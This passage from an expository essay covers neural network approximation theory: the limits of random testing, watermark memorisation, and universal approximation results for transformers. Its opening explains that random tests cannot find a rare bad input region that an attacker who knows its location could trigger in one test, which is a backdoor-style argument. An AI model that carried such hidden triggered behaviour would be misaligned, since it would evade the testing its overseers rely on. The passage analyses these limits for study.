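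Testing can show that the bad behaviour is rare, but it can't easily rule it out. It takes about 29 million random tests to have a 95% chance of hitting one particular cube out of 9.8 million. With a hundred inputs there are about 8 × 10^69 cubes, so random testing has no realistic chance of finding a single bad one, although an attacker who knows where it is could reach it in one test.

Evidence about how likely a behaviour is has to come from studying training. In the experiments of Marty and colleagues, networks came to depend on the watermark when it predicted the labels well and there were enough examples to make memorizing it useful. A cube with no training examples has nothing in it to push the network towards a particular output in this way, or to correct a wrong one.

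### Transformers

Most current language models are transformers, and the width bounds for plain networks do not apply to them directly. A transformer represents a text as T tokens, which are words or parts of words, and holds a list of d numbers for each. In an attention layer, each token receives a weighted average of information from other tokens. A feedforward layer then processes each token separately, using the same weights.

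A transformer keeps d numbers for each of T tokens, so its whole state has T·d numbers and grows with the length of the text, while d stays fixed. We therefore can't treat d as the width of a plain network with T·d inputs, because the bound max(n, m) would then falsely imply that a transformer cannot handle more than one token.

The topological arguments for larger widths don't apply to transformers either. They require each layer to be an affine map followed by a monotone activation, but the averaging weights in an attention layer depend on the input. Ren and Lim showed that attention layers and skip connections can also fold space, at least approximately. A transformer's inputs are also discrete. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of texts of 1,000 tokens is finite, about 10^4,699, and the topological arguments need continuous paths between inputs, which don't exist between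 texts.

Transformers have a limitation that plain networks don't have. If every token can attend to every other and nothing marks their positions, rearranging the tokens only rearranges the outputs. The network would give the word "dog" the same output in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

In *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?* (2019), Yun and colleagues proved that, for texts of a fixed length, this is the only restriction on which continuous functions on a compact set transformers can approximate in L^p. Adding information about position removes it. The transformers in the proof have attention layers with two heads of size 1, each computing a separate average, and feedforward layers with four hidden neurons. Only the number of layers grows with the required accuracy, so the result is a counterpart of the fixed-width theorems.

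The proof resembles the packing construction. Feedforward layers first round the inputs to a grid. Attention layers then give each token a number that identifies the token and the whole text around it, and more feedforward layers convert this number into the right output. As with plain networks, the number of layers in the construction can grow exponentially with the size of the input.

The two-network example also applies to transformers, since for any finite set of training texts, there are two transformers that agree closely on all of them and differ on some other text. The sample counts of Berner and colleagues do not apply to transformers, because they depend on how steep a bump a ReLU network of a given size can produce. Berner and colleagues leave the corresponding calculation for transformers to future work.
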